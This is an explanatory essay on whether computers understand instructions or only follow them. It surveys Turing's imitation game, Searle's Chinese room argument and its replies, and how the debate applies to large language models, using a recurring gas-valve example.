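# Do Computers Understand, or Do They Only Follow Instructions?

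## What is the difference between following an instruction and understanding it?

Computers carry out instructions. Whether they can also understand them is a question in the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) that is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing took up a version of it in 1950 and expected machines to do well. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough for understanding, and philosophers have been responding to him ever since. The debate now extends to language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and, usually after further training, answer questions and carry out tasks given in ordinary sentences. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "understand" for several abilities, so it helps to start with a single instruction and compare what different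 things can do with it.

One example is the instruction "Close the valve if the pressure passes 5 bar." The valve is on the pipe that carries gas from a compressor into a tank, and the tank can burst if it holds too much gas.

A relay can carry out an instruction to shut a valve when the pressure reaches 5 bar. At that pressure, a switch completes a circuit, and the current powers an electromagnet that shuts the valve. The relay does not process the sentence; an electrician read it and chose wiring to match. Executing the instruction means only that the relay's behavior matches it. If the plant manager rewords the instruction, the relay will behave as before until the electrician rewires it.

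A good computer program will set the same threshold whether the instruction is "shut the valve above 500 kilopascals" or "the valve may stay open only up to 5 bar", since the two pressures are equal. It will also answer correctly when asked what the valve will do at 6 bar. This ability to process symbols and instructions correctly across many wordings is syntactic competence.

The engineer knows that the valve is there to keep the tank from bursting. One night the compressor has stopped, a fire next door is heating the tank, and the open valve is the only way out for the expanding gas. When the gauge passes 5 bar, the relay and the program both shut the valve. The engineer leaves it open, because closing it would cause the accident that the instruction exists to prevent. She understands the instruction because she grasps both what it means and what it is for.

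A programmer could add "unless there is a fire", and the program would then act correctly that night too, but somebody would have to think of the next exception. The engineer did not need a list of exceptions. This is still a difference in behaviour, though, and a good enough program might match her in every case that anyone thought to try. The example cannot settle whether such a program would understand or would only be very competent, and most of the philosophical argument is about that question. Obedience does not prove a lack of understanding either, since an engineer who sees exactly what will happen may still close the valve for fear of losing her job.

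Understanding also differs from having a goal. A saboteur at the same gauge understands the instruction as well as the engineer does, but he closes the valve during the fire because he wants the tank to burst. The relay serves the plant owner's goal but, on the ordinary view, has no goal of its own. What would make a goal a system's own is therefore a separate question from whether the system understands.

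Everyday speech does not settle which of these cases involve understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that people describe missiles as heat-seeking and thermostats as trying to keep a room within a set range. If there is dry ice next to a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat will "take" the room to be colder than it is and "mistakenly" turn on the furnace. These descriptions sound natural, but by the same standard, as Searle once remarked, water running downhill tries to get to the bottom.

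### The terms

"Comprehend" and "understand" are near synonyms in ordinary English. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses them interchangeably, without confusion, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021). Someone who asks whether computers understand instructions "or only comprehend them" evidently uses "comprehend" to mean something less than "understand". But in remarks published by Big Think, the philosopher Daniel Dennett says Turing's machines showed that "competence without comprehension" is possible, so for him comprehension is what the machine lacks. This report therefore uses "syntactic competence" for what everyone grants to computers and "understanding" for what is in dispute.

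Syntax is the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining and replacing them, regardless of what they stand for. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. The instruction 6809430217, an example from Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, shows the difference. The digits 6809 and 4302 identify two places in the machine's store, and 17 identifies an operation. The machine adds the number at 6809 to the number at 4302 and puts the sum in 4302. Each step is the same whether the numbers are pressures or wages. A program is a table of such instructions. A part of the machine called the control works through the table and is built so that it cannot do otherwise.

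Another of Turing's example instructions has the same form as the valve instruction. If position 4505 contains 0, the machine goes to the instruction at 6707; otherwise it carries straight on. Suppose a sensor writes a 0 at 4505 when the pressure passes 5 bar, and the instruction at 6707 shuts the valve. If we replace the sensor with a turnstile that writes a 0 when a concert hall is full, and the valve with a gate, the same program keeps crowds out of the hall. So the syntax of this program does not determine its semantics. This does not show that no program could determine its own meaning. A far richer program might fit only one subject, and one might also count the sensor and the valve as part of the system.

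The 0 is about something in the first set-up but not in the second. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, a word that has no special connection with intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives as examples a desire for a piece of chocolate and thoughts about the real Manhattan or the fictional Harry Potter. The needle on a pressure gauge is also about something, the pressure, but only because a manufacturer printed a scale behind it and people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The engineer's belief that the tank is about to burst seems to be about the tank without needing an outside reader, and philosophers call that original intentionality. One way to put the whole dispute is to ask whether a computer's symbols could ever have original intentionality.

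Functionalism, which Searle set out to refute, is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. The encyclopedia compares this to a doorstop, which can be a brick or a wooden wedge as long as it holds the door. Pain, on this account, is roughly the state that bodily damage causes and that makes a creature pull away, so a creature with quite different insides could have it. If understanding is also defined by what it does, a computer with the right program could understand. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands because of its program.

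*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* describes the most extreme form of the opposite view, which holds that understanding requires the ability to interpret symbols and draw further inferences from the interpretation, and that computers by their nature can only manipulate symbols by instruction. The article also points out that neural networks form internal representations and can generate new variables that resemble parts of a theory, so it is not obvious on what basis one can still deny that such a system understands anything. This is a fair challenge, but a sceptic can still reply that a representation inside a network is another symbol that needs a meaning.

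### The paper machine

Turing had already described a case in which someone performs a task without knowing what it is. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* describes a chess program for a "paper machine", which consists of rules in a natural language such as English and a person who carries them out by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the rules are about chess. The operator receives a slip of paper with "N–QB7" on it, works through the rules, and writes down another string of the same sort. Somebody outside the room, who moves the pieces accordingly, sees good chess moves and may conclude that a strong player is inside.

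People did work like this during the Second World War, when Turing wrote programs in English for the codebreaking effort. The staff who carried them out, whose job title was "computer", did not need to know what the programs were doing. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which Turing published in 1950, explains the digital computer by comparing it to such a worker, who follows a book of fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The engineer at the valve can deviate from instructions, with or without permission.

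The operator does understand something, though. He can read, and he knows what it is to copy a symbol from one column to another, but he doesn't know what the symbols stand for or what the copying achieves. So a person can understand every instruction in a procedure and still not understand the procedure. An electronic computer with the same program seems to lack even the operator's limited understanding, since its control unit carries out instructions without having to read them.

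The case shows only that an operator can produce good chess moves without knowing chess. One could still argue that the operator, the rulebook and the paper together are playing chess, or ask whether an operator who memorized the whole rulebook would then know the game. Searle's Chinese room is a paper machine with Chinese in place of chess, and critics raised the same doubts about it.

### The imitation game

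In 1950 Turing proposed judging machines by their answers, without considering how they work inside. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another questions them by teleprinter, trying to tell which is the woman. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. People now call this the Turing test, though they usually mean a simpler version in which a machine and a human both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

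Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This is a forecast, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, though many accounts treat it as the pass mark. Turing's criterion is the comparison with the man.

Turing argued that examiners already use his guessing game to test understanding. In a viva voce, an oral examination, they question a candidate to find out whether he really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined examining a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be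 compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and a pleasant one, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. A recording could not keep up such an exchange. An examiner could question the valve program in the same way, asking about fires and blocked vents until it either ran out of answers or began to sound like the engineer.

Turing was replying to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person, and we don't hold each other to that standard. His reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but it is weaker against someone who merely wants more evidence than conversation provides, because we know that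 other people have brains like ours and we don't know this of a machine. Failing the test would also show little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a machine as clever as we are might still be bad at imitating us.

Language models have since done well at the simpler version. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang and mostly answered in under five words, and in 36 per cent without the character. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 23 per cent of its games, in some cases because they did not expect an AI to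 be so rude.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) reports a very different result with an older model, GPT-4. Only one participant misidentified the machine in an experiment that had no time limit and used the man-imitates-woman game as the benchmark, as Turing had asked. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which Temtsin offers as a possible explanation of the earlier passes. The two studies differ in both model and time limit, so they do not contradict each other, but together they suggest that passing depends a good deal on the conditions.

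The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They therefore did little of the viva voce questioning that Turing described as a way to test understanding, and Jones and Bergen themselves call the test one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

Better questions would help, but they have to be chosen carefully. In a Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell discusses a sentence in which a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster. Here "it" refers to the car, but if "faster" is changed to "slower", "it" refers to the truck. A language model can identify the right vehicle in both cases merely because "sports car" appears near "fast" in its training text and "mail truck" near "slow", without understanding what it means for one vehicle to pass another.

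### A definition from 1963

Another approach, which researchers were trying well before Searle, is to specify what must happen inside a system for it to understand. In the summer of 1963 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held a four-week symposium on how an artefact might understand language. Kochen, MacKay and colleagues (1964) published the outcome as *Computers and Comprehension*. On their definition, an organism, "natural or artificial", adequately understands a feature of its environment if its internal organising system can take adequate account of that feature, even if it cannot put its understanding into words. To understand language, it must also develop and use internal models as such, distinguish what it hears from what it experiences directly, and be able to learn.

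The relay takes adequate account of the pressure on an ordinary day, so the word "adequate" alone might not exclude it from the definition. It is excluded by the further requirement that a system have something equivalent to an internal model of what it understands. The relay has only a switch, while the engineer has a model of the tank, including the gas, the heat and a way out, which she uses on the night of the fire.

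Kochen and colleagues also distinguish a description of a state of affairs from a symptom of it. A gauge needle at 6 bar is a symptom of high pressure. A phone call reporting that the pressure is 6 bar is a description, and the caller may be lying or mistaken about the tank. They argue that a system needs something equivalent to a model of communication to handle the difference. This is much harder than setting the right threshold from many wordings, and an engineer could test for it.

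All of these requirements concern how a system is organised, and none of them rules out a computer. A functionalist could accept them. M. E. Maron, one of the symposium's participants, was more guarded in a companion paper, *The Logic of Interrogating a Digital Computer*. Maron (1964) asked how a machine must be organised to respond "as if it understood meanings", and wrote of "comprehension-like behavior". Sixteen years later, Searle argued that a program could respond exactly as if it understood, without understanding.

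## Does the Chinese room argument show that running a program is not enough?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program that answered questions about restaurants. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written it to simulate how people understand stories, including how they infer details that aren't in them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, we say no, although this isn't in the story. In another, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and we say that he ate it. Schank's program could give the same answers because it had a "script", a stored representation of what people know about restaurants.

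Supporters of strong AI claimed that a machine running a program like this one literally understood the story, and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle rejected both claims. He picked Schank's program because he knew it best, but he thought the same objections applied to ELIZA and to any other computer simulation of the mind. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

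### Inside the room

Searle suggested that one way to test a theory of the mind is to imagine that your own mind works the way the theory says all minds work. He imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't even confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. People outside then give him a second batch of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and later a third batch, with more English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back. All the rules identify symbols only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

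They also give him stories in English and ask him about them in English. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His English answers are just as good. Yet he answers the English questions by thinking about hamburgers and angry customers, and the Chinese ones by matching shapes. With the Chinese, he is behaving like a computer and understands nothing. Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing more than he has when he works on the Chinese.

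The English stories make it harder to dismiss the argument as a quibble about the word "understand", because the same person answers equally well in both languages but plainly understands only the English. Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and he agreed. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument relies only on the clear cases at the two ends, and he put the computer at the bottom, saying its understanding "is zero".

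Searle also explained why people talk as if machines understood. Our tools serve our purposes, he argued, so we describe them in terms that really apply to us, as when we say that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell. He thought the issue would not be worth discussing if people meant only this when they said that a computer understands. But the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had claimed that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people, and Searle took that claim literally.

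Searle's case against the other conclusion, that the program explains human understanding, was weaker. If the program can run without any understanding, it cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of what happens when someone reads English. Searle acknowledged that he had not ruled this out, and claimed only that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

### Two versions of the argument

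The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument against strong AI as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something false. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for conversing in Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to every system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program, whichever it is, and still not understand Chinese.
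3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese. This premise combines the claim that he would not understand Chinese, which few people dispute, with the claim that he would be the system that runs the program. If the system is the man together with his rulebook and papers, his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show whether the system understands it. Most of the debate over the Chinese room has been about this second claim.

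Some critics rejected the thought experiment's premise. In 2001, Robert Damper complained that a program able to hold such conversations was science fiction, and asked what anyone could learn from so fanciful an idea. His objection is weaker now that programs can hold such conversations. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who opposed Searle, had already accepted the possibility in Scientific American in 1990. They pointed out that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs, so a suitable symbol-manipulating machine should be able to pass the Turing test.

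In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which starts from three axioms:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, which is to say that they have semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are not minds and are not enough to produce them.

Searle's argument depends on the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, and he uses the Chinese room to support that claim. But he later called it a "simple logical truth" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, and if it is one, it needs no thought experiment to support it.

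The claim that syntax is not enough for meaning does look like a logical truth about the formal systems of logicians, who have to say separately what their symbols stand for. A running computer is different because it is a physical machine in which some voltages cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be enough to make a cake. The parody fails because following a recipe has physical effects that the written recipe alone does not.

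Searle had an answer to this in his 1980 article. A program as such, he said, has no causal power except to produce the next stage of the program when the machine is running. Anything else the machine can do comes from its materials, and we can always run the same program on different materials. The parody is vulnerable here, since a recipe calls for flour and butter, and no one gets a cake by following it with sand. A program calls for no particular ingredients. Still, Chalmers is right that "programs are syntactic" tells us very little about what happens when one is running. To find that out we have to look at a case, and Searle's case is the room. (Whether a machine even has syntax apart from somebody's interpretation is a separate question, which Searle raised in the 1990s.)

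### What Searle allows

Searle said that machines can obviously think, because we are machines and we think, though people often take him to have said the opposite. He thought that an artificial machine could think too if it duplicated the relevant causes in the brain. It might not need the same materials, since Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff. He thought experiments would have to settle which materials could work, just as they would settle whether anything could photosynthesise without chlorophyll. He even accepted that a digital computer could think, in the trivial sense that humans think and can be described as digital computers.

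Searle denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (Searle, 1990), he again separated this claim from the question of whether a machine can think. So he had no real objection when critics told him that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. He replied only that this changes the subject, because strong AI had been a precise claim about programs, and a device that understood partly because of its chemistry would not support it.

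In Searle's view, understanding is a biological phenomenon like lactation or photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of photosynthesis to produce sugar, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. The comparison assumes that understanding is like sugar, which needs the right chemistry. But understanding might be more like addition, since a computer that simulates an adding machine produces correct sums that we can use. Searle would say that the adding machine doesn't understand what its numerals mean. That is true, but it doesn't settle what a machine would need in order to understand them.

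### Could the whole system understand?

Searle heard many objections when he gave the argument as a talk, and the journal later published his article with 27 commentaries. The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the central processor of a computer. The system also includes the rulebook, the store of Chinese symbols and the scrap paper on which he keeps his intermediate results. According to this reply, the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

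Searle found it hard to believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. He also argued against it. He imagined the man memorising the rulebook and all the symbols, doing the calculations in his head, and leaving the room to work outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, but he still doesn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". Searle concluded that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

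Some of Searle's opponents replied that memorising the rules would not turn the man into the system. David Cole and Ned Block both compared the result to multiple personality, with two people in one head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese. Searle had already considered a similar idea. He answered that the part of the man that understands English knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this second description fits the English-speaking man, who sees the symbols as squiggles. Searle needs to show that it also fits the Chinese system, and he only asserts that it does.

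Searle also worried that the systems reply might imply that stomachs understand things. At some level of description a stomach processes information and runs programs, so it might understand if having the right inputs, outputs and program were enough. It would not help to say that a stomach takes in food while the room takes in information, because the Chinese is not information to the man either, and an observer could treat digestion as a code. But to get a sensible answer from a stomach to an unexpected question about a restaurant, the observer would have to make up a code that produced one, and would then be the one answering. The room would give the same answer whatever code the observer had in mind. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the room understands.

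### A mind that is neither the man nor the room

Another objection, the virtual-mind reply, holds that running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room as a whole. This avoids attributing understanding to a heap of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a mind to a character in a video game. A game might have a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console can't be both clever and stupid, so the characters must be distinct from it.

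Cole supported this by considering what the conversations would be like. Schank's program could handle only a few questions about what somebody else did in a restaurant. To pass for a Chinese speaker, the room would also have to answer "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, and his memories and opinions would not influence them. He contributes only the labor. Cole then supposed that the program also answers questions in Korean, that the Korean answers express different memories and beliefs from the Chinese ones, and that each speaker denies knowing the other's language. The room would then seem to contain two minds, neither of them Searle's. So if anybody understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle, and his failure to understand it is no evidence that nobody does.

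Cole's argument shows that the person in the room can fail to understand Chinese without this settling whether anything else there understands it, but it doesn't show that anything else does. A novelist can give a character a height and strong political opinions, and the character still understands nothing. One might answer that the novelist understands the character's lines while writing them, whereas no one in the room understands the lines as they go out. But somebody wrote the rules, and Searle thought that all the apparent understanding in a computer was really in the minds of its programmers and users.

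The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room as big as India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding that did not affect anyone's own consciousness. The idea does sound odd, but if such a mind existed, we would expect the people doing the processing to be unaware of it, much as neurons are unaware of the thoughts they help to produce.

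### Does it follow from the man's ignorance?

Searle's answer to the systems reply relies on the principle that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of that person understands it. Principles of this form are not always true. Jack Copeland gives the example of a cricketer catching a ball. Parts of the cricketer's brain solve tensor equations to work out where the ball will land, although the cricketer may never have heard of a tensor. The original room argument makes the opposite inference, that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man, who is part of it, doesn't. This is no more reliable, since a whole brain can understand English even though no single neuron does.

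A defender of Searle could say that understanding is a special case, because if something in my head understood Chinese, surely I would be able to tell. Usually I would, because what one part of my mind grasps is available to the rest, and I can act on it or put it into other words. This connection is missing in the man who has memorised the program. If a passer-by handed him a note in Chinese saying that his coat was on fire, he could work through the rules in his head and write a suitable reply, but he would not know to put out the fire.

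Searle could rightly use this case to show that the man doesn't understand the note, but his critics could use it too. The Chinese-speaking system, if there is one, has no access to the man's eyes or hands, so its knowledge does him no good. Because the two are so separate, we can't tell from the man's testimony what the other system understands. The case also suggests that a system so cut off from the world would have only a limited understanding of fire, which is the idea behind the robot reply.

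A few critics go further and suggest that the man himself may understand Chinese. Larry Hauser accuses Searle of moving from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", when the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. People do sometimes know more than they realise, but the man can't translate a word of the conversation or act on any of it, and if that counts as understanding Chinese, the word "understanding" means very little.

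So the man's failure to understand doesn't show that nothing he implements understands. That doesn't mean something he implements does understand, and Searle was right to say that the systems reply begs the question if its only support is that the Chinese answers are good. But functionalists can also support the reply with a general theory that any system with the right organisation would understand. Describing such a system and adding that it doesn't understand does not refute this theory. The room illustrates the doubts of people who already find functionalism implausible, but it need not persuade anyone else.

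### Water pipes and brain cells

Perhaps Schank's program failed to understand because it worked on sentence-like symbols. Suppose that a program instead simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the program does everything her brain does, it seems arbitrary to say that she understands and it doesn't. Searle called this the brain-simulator reply. He found it odd coming from supporters of strong AI, since their central idea had been that we could understand the mind without studying the brain.

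Searle replied with a version of the room in which the man operates a huge set of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse, or junction between nerve cells, in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man receives Chinese symbols, he looks up which valves to turn and turns them, and the answers come out at the far end. He doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do, or that the man and the pipes do together. Searle argued that the pipes copy the pattern of nerve firings but leave out what matters, the brain's causal power to produce mental states.

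The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument has shifted here. In the first room, Searle could report that he himself did not understand. Now he is asking us to agree that waterworks don't understand, which is a much older kind of appeal. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill, and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another in the pattern of a brain's firing nerve cells, and asked whether the nation would then be in pain.

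What we would see inside the system gives Searle little support, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells releasing chemicals to one another, and he accepts that brains understand. He has to say that brains do something more than pass signals in the same pattern as the pipes. That may be true, since understanding could depend on chemistry as well as on the order of events, as milk production does. But the thought experiment gives us no reason to think so, and Searle never identified the chemical or physical feature that makes the difference.

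The difficulty gets worse if the replacement happens slowly. Suppose a man called Otto has a disease that kills his nerve cells one at a time. Each time a cell fails, surgeons replace it with an artificial one, which Searle, in his room, controls by radio according to a rulebook. Every artificial cell does exactly what the lost one did, so Otto talks and behaves as before. By the end, Searle is running Otto's whole brain. If Otto has stopped understanding English, when did it happen, and would he notice? Zenon Pylyshyn, who proposed a version with computer chips in 1980, said that you would probably keep speaking just as you do now, except that eventually you would stop meaning anything by it.

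It is not a problem for Searle that nobody can name the exact moment when Otto stops understanding. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, and nobody can name that moment either. But a balding man can see that his hair is going, whereas Otto would still say, with apparent sincerity, that he understood, and no test of his behaviour would show otherwise. Searle can accept this, but he must then say that understanding could disappear without changing anything Otto says or does. Cole imagines that each of his own nerve cells is conscious and that each finds it incredible that their joint activity could produce somebody who understands English. The cells would be wrong, and we may be no better placed to judge whether the pipes could produce understanding.

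### The luminous room

Searle and the Churchlands debated the argument in the January 1990 issue of Scientific American. In their best-known reply, the Churchlands imagined a person waving a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the person concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but a hand moves it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. The failure to see light is therefore a poor reason to reject Maxwell's theory, and the Churchlands thought that our failure to see understanding in the Chinese room was no better a reason to conclude that running a program is not enough.

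The comparison works well against the water pipes, where we are judging an unfamiliar system from outside and nothing seems to be going on. It works less well against the original room, because the man there is telling us that he himself doesn't understand, and he ought to know. The theories also differ. A physicist can calculate how fast the magnet would have to move and build a device to test the answer, but nobody can yet say how much symbol manipulation, or what kind, would add up to understanding. The Churchlands show that Searle's impression might mislead us, but Maxwell's theory had support beyond the failure of the magnet objection.

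Steven Pinker argued that Searle slows a mental process down until we no longer recognise it, just as the waving hand slows electromagnetic waves down until we no longer see them. A person who did one multiplication every second would need about 32 years to do a billion, and a large language model does many billions for each word. Daniel Dennett thought speed was essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't clever in any useful way. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The room's slowness can explain why it seems unintelligent to us, but speeding it up would not obviously change what it understands.

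The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room understands no Chinese. They thought it used the wrong kind of computation, because it applied rules to sentence-like symbols, whereas the brain uses a network that transforms patterns of activity. Andy Clark similarly accepted that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but not that the same was true of every neural network. By 2015, Schank himself was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". So the program that Searle attacked has few defenders left. But he meant his argument to apply to all programs, including a neural network running on an ordinary computer. The man in the room could do the network's multiplications with a pencil and still understand no more about hamburgers than before.

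### How do we know about anyone else?

Some critics answered Searle much as Turing had answered Jefferson. They argued that we credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, so we should treat a computer the same way. Searle called this the other-minds reply and dismissed it in a paragraph. He said the question is what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, whatever our evidence for it. He argued that it can't be just a computational process with the right output, because that can exist without any understanding.

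Searle is right that evidence for a thing is different from the thing. But he relies on the Chinese room to show that the process can exist without understanding, and if the room doesn't show that, neither does his short answer. He also has to explain when we should trust the evidence. He says that we attribute minds to dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because they seem to be made of the same sort of stuff as us, with eyes, a nose and skin. He agrees that we would also attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour and that its materials were irrelevant.

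Searle allows that Martians might understand although their brains are unlike ours. We could not judge them by what their brains are made of, so we would have to go by their behaviour and wait to see whether a program explained it. We could also discover that a program explains our own behaviour. If Otto's surgery worked, it would show that the materials of his brain made no difference to his behaviour. By Searle's rule for the robot, we should then stop thinking that Otto had a mind, and perhaps begin to wonder about everybody else. Searle would refuse, because he thinks that any study of the mind has to start from the fact that people have minds. Most of us would agree, but that starting point gives him no way to tell which Martians or unfamiliar machines understand.

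### The room in the age of language models

Searle died on 17 September 2025, aged 93. His argument now comes up often in discussions of language models, usually as a starting point. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) credits it with establishing the "canonical syntax/semantics divide", and *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) connects it to the problem of other minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to introduce the question of understanding, but calls the framing "tendentious" because Searle presented a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible. The logic would be the same with any language the man didn't know, though a reader who speaks Chinese may find it harder to see the symbols as squiggles.

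Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a separate reason for scepticism about language models. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Their claim is about the sentences the models produce, and it could be true or false whether or not the Chinese room argument succeeds.

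*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticizes both sides for arguing over who or what in the room understands without saying what understanding is. It also points out that a Chinese speaker can answer arithmetic questions about any numbers, so the rulebook must let the man do the same. A finite book can't list the answer to every multiplication problem, so it has to contain a method, and the man who follows that method is multiplying whether or not he knows it. This matters because many people picture the room as an enormous phrasebook, and it is easy to believe that a phrasebook understands nothing. Searle never said the room was a phrasebook. He allowed the program to be as sophisticated as anyone liked, and a sophisticated program makes the systems reply look less silly.

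A language model's rulebook also differs from Schank's in that nobody wrote it. Schank's team wrote their scripts by hand, so one could say that the program's knowledge that angry customers don't tip was really the programmers'. In a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, the writer Robert Wright described how training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections until it gets good at predicting text. Wright said that the text starts out as gibberish to the machine, but that the machine ends up with a representation of what the words mean.

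Suppose the man in the room is running such a model, and the plant with the gas tank uses it for advice. Someone at the plant sends in a note in Chinese to report that the compressor has stopped, there is a fire next door, and the pressure has just passed 5 bar. The man does his multiplications and hands back some symbols that mean "Leave the valve open". He doesn't know there is a tank. Nobody wrote a rule about fires, and without the fire the answer would have been to close the valve, so something in the calculation took account of what the valve is for.

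Searle's position doesn't change. The network's representations are numbers, and to the man in the room they are more squiggles. The people who wrote the training text knew about tanks and fires. Both points are correct, but it is now harder to say, as Searle did in 1980, that all the apparent understanding is in the minds of the people who program the machine and those who use it. The programmers may know nothing about gas, and the user is asking because he doesn't know what to do.

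A language model's own answers are no help in deciding whether it understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle, it answered that his argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. A language model learns from text that includes both confident claims to understand and summaries of Searle, so it could produce either answer whether or not it understood anything.

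### What survives the replies

Almost everyone who accepts Searle's set-up agrees that the man understands no Chinese. This refutes one form of strong AI, in which whatever carries out a program's steps comes to understand by doing so. Schank had sometimes written as if the computer understood and sometimes as if the program did. After Searle, anyone who claims that there is understanding in a computer has to say what does the understanding, and the processor is a bad candidate.

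The room also raises a problem for Turing's oral examination. An examiner who hears good answers normally knows whom to credit, because there is only one candidate. With the room, the examiner might be right that the answers show a grasp of hamburgers, but still not know whether to credit the whole system, a virtual Chinese speaker or the people who wrote the rules. Asking more questions in Chinese would not settle this, because it would only produce more good answers.

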